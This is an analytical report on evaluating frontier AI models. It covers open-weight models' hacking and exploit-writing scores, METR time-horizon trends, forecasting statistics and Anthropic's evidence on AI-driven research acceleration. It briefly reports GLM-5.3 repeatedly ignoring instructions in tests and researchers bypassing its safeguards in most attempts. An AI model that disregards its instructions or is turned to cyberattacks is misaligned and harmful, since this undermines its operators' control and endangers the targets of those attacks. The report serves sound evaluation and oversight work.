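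GLM-5.3 followed two months later and looked like a modest update, because Z.ai had kept the same base model and changed only the post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. But Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3* that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, the model solved 105 within two hours each, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to a news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

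Anyone who assumed that an unchanged base model meant unchanged risk would have been badly wrong. A routine hacking test could have shown this, but the choice of test mattered. On CyberGym, which Z.ai used to measure how well models find flaws, the score rose only from 77.2 to 84.5. Testers who relied on that result alone would have missed the much larger change in the model's ability to exploit flaws.

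Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation during the delay.

The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in the contrast they drew between GLM-5.3 and its own models. But CAISI had already found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

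The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out complex cyberattacks and did not reliably follow instructions. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, a problem the attack scenarios did not reveal.

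### When the tests confirm the belief

Most published tests of open-weight models have shown, as people expected, that the model is behind the best closed ones. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported this for DeepSeek's models, although it also found security shortcomings. In November CAISI reported the same for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, even though it was the most capable Chinese model at the time. Developers' own tests of smaller models and minor updates, such as Google DeepMind's tests of its Flash models, have mostly had similar results.

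Sometimes testing shows that a model is weaker than its developer suggested. DeepSeek's published results for V4 Pro placed it about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, including some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. An evaluator relying on DeepSeek's figures would have been too worried about the model.

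That eight-month figure describes general ability, and the gap can be smaller in hacking. On short hacking tasks, the UK's AISI found V4 Pro comparable to a closed model only five months older. By CAISI's measures, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking. So a belief based on general scores can be right about a model overall but underestimate its hacking ability. On AISI's long simulated attacks, however, each model was roughly seven months behind or more. AISI did little to adapt its methods to the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

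Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a belief was confirmed. The British and American institutes tested it in July 2026, a week after its launch and days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was well behind the leading models. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In AISI's simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

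But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, only about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. People were right to believe that the model was behind the frontier but wrong if they inferred that it was safe, because the frontier had moved so far that a model well behind it could still do damage.

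### Why nobody can turn the cases into a rate

The error rate is the number of releases wrongly believed to be safe divided by the number believed to be safe, and neither number is available.

The count of errors includes only those that somebody found and made public. If a company releases a model untested and nobody examines it closely, a hidden problem goes uncounted and the release seems to have been safe. Outside testers also don't choose models at random. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they might be the best open-weight models at hacking, so testing them was more likely to turn up a surprise than testing an ordinary release.

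The number of releases is even harder to establish. The download page for GLM-5.3 lists 3 versions of this one model that people have trained further and 37 compressed copies. Few of them are likely to be tested for dangerous capabilities. Most of the compressed copies are probably no more dangerous than the original, but further training can change a model's behaviour or remove its refusals. Companies also use models internally, and METR has complained that the public hears about these only when they are released, if ever. If a company wrongly believes that one of them is safe, the public may never find out, and outsiders can't count the models for which the belief was correct.

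OpenAI reported releasing five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025. If the flattering update was one of the five, the failure rate was 20%, but with so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. OpenAI gave the count only because an update had failed, so the estimate is too high to apply to other models. The failure was also in the model's behaviour, so it is almost no evidence of how often developers underestimate dangerous abilities.

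To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 models believed to be safe are dangerous, testers would need to test about 3,000 of them in a row without finding a dangerous one. That assumes the tests catch every dangerous model. If they catch only half, testers would need about 6,000 clean results. The models would also have to be similar enough to count as a single group, and results from the models of 2025 might not apply to those of 2027.

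Routine testing is still the most practical way to learn more about how often models believed to be safe are not, because it covers models that nobody suspects and records results that confirm the belief. For the record to be useful, developers would have to publish those results as well as the surprising ones. They would also need to test behaviour as well as capabilities, or the record would leave out errors like those OpenAI made with GPT-4o.

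## How well do past results predict the next model's?

A published record of routine results is most useful if it lets testers predict the next model's result. A tester who expects a score between 40 and 50 will notice a 70. If past results only narrow the forecast to between 20 and 90, a 70 is unremarkable and the record has helped little. The best evidence on how narrow such forecasts can be comes from tests of software skill and general ability, for which researchers have several years of results.

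### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time-horizon series is the best known of these. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR times paid professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, as they attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model on each task several times and records how often the model succeeds.

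Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the decline. METR (2026) gives the formula:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero, so *p* is σ(0), which is one half.

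The formula is easier to read as odds, because the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β. Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and β is 1. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a 30-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on an 8-hour task. The same curve therefore gives an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

A model with a 2-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

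### The starting year matters

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives how long horizons take to double.

| Published | Models | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original set | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 228 tasks, plus old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 196 days |
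| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 228 tasks | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 228 tasks | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Public models, including those of 2026 | Largely software, with much longer tasks added | About 3.6 months (110 days) |

METR published the three January figures together, and they differ mainly in the start date of the trend line. Starting in 2019 gives a longer series but includes models from a slower period, while starting in 2024 leaves fewer points, so one unusual model can change the trend. The start date makes a large difference to a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of 320 minutes, or a little over 5 hours. A year of growth would bring that to about 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 hours at the middle one and 92 hours at the fastest.

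The November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It is longer than the 89-day doubling time METR estimated in January, but that isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because both the tasks and the models had changed. In January, METR's switch to a larger task set had by itself shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

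### Putting models and questions on one scale

Human time works as a measure of difficulty only if somebody can time people on the tasks. To combine tests of many kinds, researchers use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that places models and questions on one scale. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

*p* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

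where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. At an ability of 1.5 the chance is σ(1), or 73%, and at 0.5 it is 27%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the stronger model would have a 56% chance and the weaker one 44%, so a single answer would be very weak evidence of which was better.

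A computer estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best match the record of right and wrong answers. The models don't all need to take the same tests. If models A and B took one test and models B and C took another, researchers can use B's results to compare A with C. They can also predict how C would do on the first test.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's method is a form of item response theory that ties difficulty to human time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, doesn't use human time. It treats whole benchmarks much as item response theory treats questions, and computes one ability score for each model. This lets Epoch AI combine benchmarks that have only the tested models in common, but the scores have no natural unit. Adding ten to every ability and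 every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI had to choose a scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is better than GPT-5, but a tester can't tell from the score alone what the model can do.

### Which trend line predicts best?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several kinds of trend line would have predicted later models' results. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch AI built the last two with item response theory.

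It fitted eight curves to each metric. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and all other models. A third was a line that could bend once if the data justified it. The other five could curve upwards: a line with a mild logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

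A flexible curve can always fit past results, so Epoch AI tested the curves on results it had left out of the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed over the following six months. It then added one more release, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this until it ran out of data. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, mimics real forecasting because each prediction uses only earlier results.

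Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance as its main test. It also checked errors for the next release alone and over 3, 9 and 12 months. To see whether the conclusions depended on which models it counted, it repeated the tests with only record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with two versions of the data that had a value for every day. It also removed data points in turn to see whether a different curve would perform best.

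Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, so the results don't establish an exact growth rate.

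WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup that developers haven't concentrated on in training. The three metrics that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. The difference may be real, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect.

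This is less encouraging for forecasters than it first appears, because by 2026 Epoch AI already knew that the distinction between reasoning models and others mattered. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before any existed. Someone who drew a reasonable straight line in mid-2024 would have missed both the jump in performance and the faster improvement. Once developers adopt a new way of training, testers should give most weight to models trained that way, even if that leaves only a handful of results.

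### Predicting a change of pace

People who expected a change of pace have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast that year, perhaps reaching an 8-hour horizon by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. The newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over 2 hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up somewhat, but without the very large jump those arguments suggested.

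Early in 2026 another post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would instead slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is still about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

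Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on how researchers score a test. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on "research taste", the judgement used to choose experiments. One of its two measures sped up partway through the series and then doubled every few months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The other showed no significant break and doubled about every 14.6 months (interval 8.4 to 29.8). Two testers who each tracked a different measure would have confidently made quite different predictions about the next model.

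The choice of growth curve affects short-term forecasts less than long-term ones. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they described the past equally well. Under steady exponential growth, models would reach a horizon of one month around September 2028, while under an accelerating quadratic curve they would reach it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the same two curves were more than two and a half years apart, and a curve that levels off almost never reached it. These differences are serious for anyone planning years ahead, but testers forecasting results for a model due in three months can mostly ignore them, unless something about the new model's training has changed.

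### A forecast that seemed to fail

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra raised her central guess to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

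Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. On March 5, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

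The trend may not have failed. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with the three doubling times that METR published in January gives horizons of about 7, 8 and 10 hours for a model released two and a half months later. All three lie inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the new result couldn't show which doubling time was right.

Whether Opus 4.6 looked like a surprise or an ordinary step depended on a handful of METR's tasks. About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, and when METR left them out, its estimate for the model fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what the slowest trend predicts. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

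Because of how the curve is fitted, better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to account for, the curve could fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's January forecast and far below her March one. The comparison is loose because METR had introduced harder tasks after warning in May that its existing ones gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. But it suggests that forecasters shouldn't abandon a long trend because of one result near the top of a test's range.

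### Why the pace is steadier than the level

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, although usually only a few people attempt each task and some of them fail. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

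An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but it does change the date at which models cross a fixed level. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by a little over four months. That is longer than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a developer who set an alert threshold in hours of human work could get the warning one model late.

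An error that grows with the length of the task would be worse, because it would bend the trend line. For example, METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

Nguyen and Fithian examined another possible source of distortion, METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. They dropped the assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It was close to what METR assumed over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

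Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's formula on all 12 measures they tried. It substantially changed the horizons of several GPT-4-era models, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. But they don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled the result, the points were almost identical to METR's published line. METR's trend therefore seems to be a good record of rising ability, while the conversion into minutes and hours is less reliable.

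They also warn that tasks longer than a day may have flat or steep stretches of their own. If so, the next apparent jump in time horizons could come from the tasks rather than the model. Repeating the same tasks would do little to settle this, because a system tends to get the same result on a given task every time, so testers who want a sharper forecast need more tasks. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

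Horizon estimates differ more at higher success rates. For what was apparently Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes when defined for a task of average difficulty for its length, and about 5 minutes when defined for a task picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

### From general ability to a dangerous one

On this evidence, the next leading model will very probably be better at software than the last one, and the improvement will be roughly in line with the recent pace. Testers of dangerous abilities need to forecast a particular skill, and a general trend is a much weaker guide to that.

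Outside software, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but at very different levels, so nobody can work out a time horizon for biology from one for programming. In some fields the method fails. Nguyen and Fithian describe work by METR in which the time humans needed was a poor predictor of whether models could answer questions about videos, and a later study that found the same for a broad range of paid work. Models also lag on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

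Performance on practical work can fall far short of what a benchmark trend suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted ECI scores into 80% time horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published for their internal research work. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the conversion, and Naam acknowledges that the ECI may not be the ideal measure and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even if these objections accounted for most of the gap, a tester would be unwise to treat the converted number as a measurement.

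Item response theory helps explain why a smooth trend can coexist with abrupt results on a single task. Testers can use the trend to estimate the next model's ability. To predict its score on a dangerous task, they also need the task's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. They can't estimate either precisely while every model fails, because the failures show only that the task is too hard for the models tested so far.

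A few successes aren't enough to predict the next model's success rate either. Suppose a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts and the next model's ability is one unit higher. The success rate rises to about 1.3% if the task's discrimination is 1, but to about 67% if it is 6. Anthropic's testers were in roughly this position after Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits. Even with a perfect forecast of Mythos Preview's ECI score, they wouldn't have known to expect 181 exploits.

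General scores still help somewhat in predicting hacking ability. But the gap in general scores overestimated by two or three months how far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier in hacking, an error of more than half a doubling at METR's latest pace. The general gap was a more accurate predictor on AISI's long simulated attacks.

In biology, the same kind of forecast can be wrong for only part of a test. Claude Haiku 5.5's general score would have roughly predicted how well it designs new RNA sequences, but it would have been misleading about how well the model predicts the properties of RNA sequences.

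Testers can predict better by keeping a separate series of results for each dangerous ability and including tasks that current models can solve some of the time. Those partial successes let them estimate how difficulty rises towards the dangerous task. For example, before any model had finished AISI's simulated network attack, testers could extrapolate from the number of steps models had completed.

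## How many past results does it take to recognise a jump?

A new score counts as a jump only if it lies further from the forecast than ordinary scores do. Every model scores a little above or below its trend line, because developers improve their models unevenly and tests are noisy. Testers with few past results can't tell how much of this scatter is normal, so they can be confident only about very large jumps, but they can recognise smaller ones as they collect more results.

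### The margin around the next point

Suppose testers have scores for *n* earlier models and fit a straight line to them by release date. If progress continues as before, 95% of new scores should fall within this distance of the line:

*t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *m*)²/*S*)

Statisticians call this range a prediction interval. The scatter, *s*, is the typical distance of the earlier scores from the line. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, and 1/*n* accounts for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further ahead testers predict. Here *x*₀ is the new release date, *m* is the average of the earlier dates, and *S* is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The multiplier *t* comes from a standard table and is large when *n* is small, because a few points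 give a poor estimate of the scatter.

Suppose five models were released at times 1 to 5, a sixth is due at time 6, and the scatter is 1 index point. The average date is 3 and *S* is 10, so the last term is 9/10, or 0.9. The square root of 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 is 1.45, and multiplying it by the scatter and by *t*, which is 3.18, gives a margin of 4.6 points. The table gives the margin for other numbers of evenly spaced releases, and what it would be if testers knew the scatter beforehand.

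| Earlier results | Margin, scatter estimated from them | Margin, scatter already known |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

A fourth result cuts the margin by 16 points even if it is unsurprising, while the ninth to twentieth results together cut it by less than 1 point. Routine tests of unremarkable models are therefore most valuable early in a series, including each time a developer replaces a test that is no longer useful with a new one.

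Most of the early improvement comes from learning how widely results scatter. Testers could learn some of this faster by running the same tests on the same model repeatedly, but that measures only the noise in the test, not how unevenly the developer's models improve from one release to the next.

Even a good series produces false alarms. A 95% interval excludes 5% of ordinary models, half of them because they score above it. If results were independent, a developer who tracks 20 abilities would see at least one result outside its interval in 64% of ordinary releases. A 99% interval would reduce that share to 18%, but it would raise the margin from 3.1 points to 4.7 after eight results, and from 6.8 to about 16 after four. Testers would then miss more real jumps. They already miss about half of the jumps that are only as large as the margin, because the new score is as likely to land below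 its expected value as above it.

### Claude Mythos Preview against the earlier line

Anthropic introduced its capability index, AECI, in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It copied the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and added its own test results. The Anthropic system card describes data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link Epoch AI's data to Anthropic's, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. To draw its trend, Anthropic used the best configuration of each model and left out any model that didn't set a new record.

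When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, it reported how far both new models were from the earlier trend line. Scores had risen by about 13.6 points a year across eight record-setting models, ending with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, or less than a month ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

With eight earlier results, the margin is 3.1 times the scatter if the releases were roughly evenly spaced. Mythos Preview was outside the 95% range if the scatter was less than about 1.9 points, and Opus 4.7 was inside it if the scatter was more than about 0.3. With only four earlier results, Mythos Preview would have been outside the range only if the scatter was below about 0.85 points. With three, the scatter would have had to be below 0.25, and Anthropic would have had little basis for saying it was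 more than a good model.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic measured the new model as precisely as the old ones. It couldn't, because most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's error bars were large. If the earlier scatter was 1 point, an extra standard error of between 2.5 and 3 points in the new score would bring Mythos Preview back inside the range. Testers can easily have this problem with a real jump, because most existing tests will be too easy for a much more capable model.

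Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get the error bars. It also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the trend still bent upwards. Finally, it repeated the calculation as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. This last check is particularly useful against false alarms because it could show whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new.

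Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards but that the size of the bend depended heavily on the data and method. It was least sure about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The public evidence shows that Mythos Preview was probably above trend, but it's too weak to show by how much.

### A step or a steeper climb?

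To measure acceleration, Anthropic split its trend in two at one model, fitted a line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

A single high score can produce a range like this. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year until one model lands 6 points above the trend line. If testers place the breakpoint two months before that model, they find a gain of 8.5 points in two months, or 51 points a year, which is 3.4 times the earlier rate. Placing it five months before the model gives a ratio of about 2, and placing it a year before gives 1.4. An analyst who picks the breakpoint with the highest ratio will find accelerations that aren't there.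 Anthropic reported the full range, which at least let readers see how much the ratio depended on the breakpoint.

After a one-off step, the next leading model should be about as far above the old trend line as the last one was, while on a steeper climb the gap keeps growing. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

Anthropic's method left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because the model set no record, but its ordinary score suggested that whatever had improved Mythos Preview had not improved the company's other models. This evidence is weak, because Opus 4.7 came out only nine days after Mythos Preview and Anthropic may have trained it too early to benefit. Still, a company that tested only its most powerful models would not have had this evidence.

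Measuring a change in the rate of progress takes more results than spotting one outlier. Suppose progress doubles from 13.6 points a year to 27.2, the scatter is 1 point, and testers know the old rate exactly. After six months and four evenly spaced models, their 95% range for the ratio of the new rate to the old would be about 1.15 to 2.85. After a year and eight models, it would be about 1.8 to 2.2. A developer whose safety rules depend on whether progress has doubled may have to wait most of a year for a clear answer, while using the new models throughout.

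### Who or what caused the bend?

Anthropic's rules contain such a threshold, which would be reached if AI were compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. The most direct was that staff had interviewed the people behind the improvements, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

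It also pointed out that the slope reflects help from the models used to build Mythos Preview, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. That is correct about the model, but it would not be reassuring if the company's research were already speeding up.

The third reason came from a survey in which technical staff thought, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would still be less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Finally, staff had made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution on its own, but when the company looked into them, each contribution turned out to be smaller than claimed or different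 from what was claimed.

The survey argument is the easiest to attack. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the survey's fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic would be as well off if it lost all its AI tools but its staff could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article describes this as very unlikely. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal Slack poll that 130 people chose to answer.

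The step from productivity to progress is no more certain. Cotra (2026) estimates it with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Anthropic's reasoning implies that labour would have to speed up by nearly 40 times. Because these estimates are so far apart, a survey answer of 4 can't show that progress was well short of doubling.

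Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. It gave most weight to its staff's daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing a senior researcher.

### What METR could see

METR (2026) had already found Anthropic's published evidence on this subject thin. In May, it reviewed the company's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Mythos Preview. That report also relied on a staff survey. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation of research and overlooked the danger of a large speed-up before that point.

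METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had since been in use for months, METR had run its own tests on it, and nobody had reported that the model could automate a key field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

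By August Anthropic was publicly saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report that was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because no data series available to Anthropic could distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers of the public version learned that the estimate was below 2, but not how close it was.

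In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published that review in November alongside a much larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have surprised them if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

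That range was a judgement based on all the evidence. The AECI data gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its method, the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An ordinary confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty from such choices, because it takes the breakpoint and set of models as given.

METR also guessed AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. If so, Anthropic may have been right about Mythos Preview in April even if AI was driving much of its progress by October.

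Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. METR could say that it had seen this evidence and its conclusions depended on it. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

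Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material. From the public version, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That week, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What the unreleased models added

METR's series included models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that, from the public models alone, someone could reasonably argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step, after which progress continued at the old rate. The unreleased models were too far above that path for the step alone to explain them. Adding these and other recent models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to about 1.9.

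The number changed little compared with its uncertainty. It matters more that a step alone no longer fits the data, because that affects every forecast of the next model. Outsiders who tracked only public releases would have missed the most informative points in the series.

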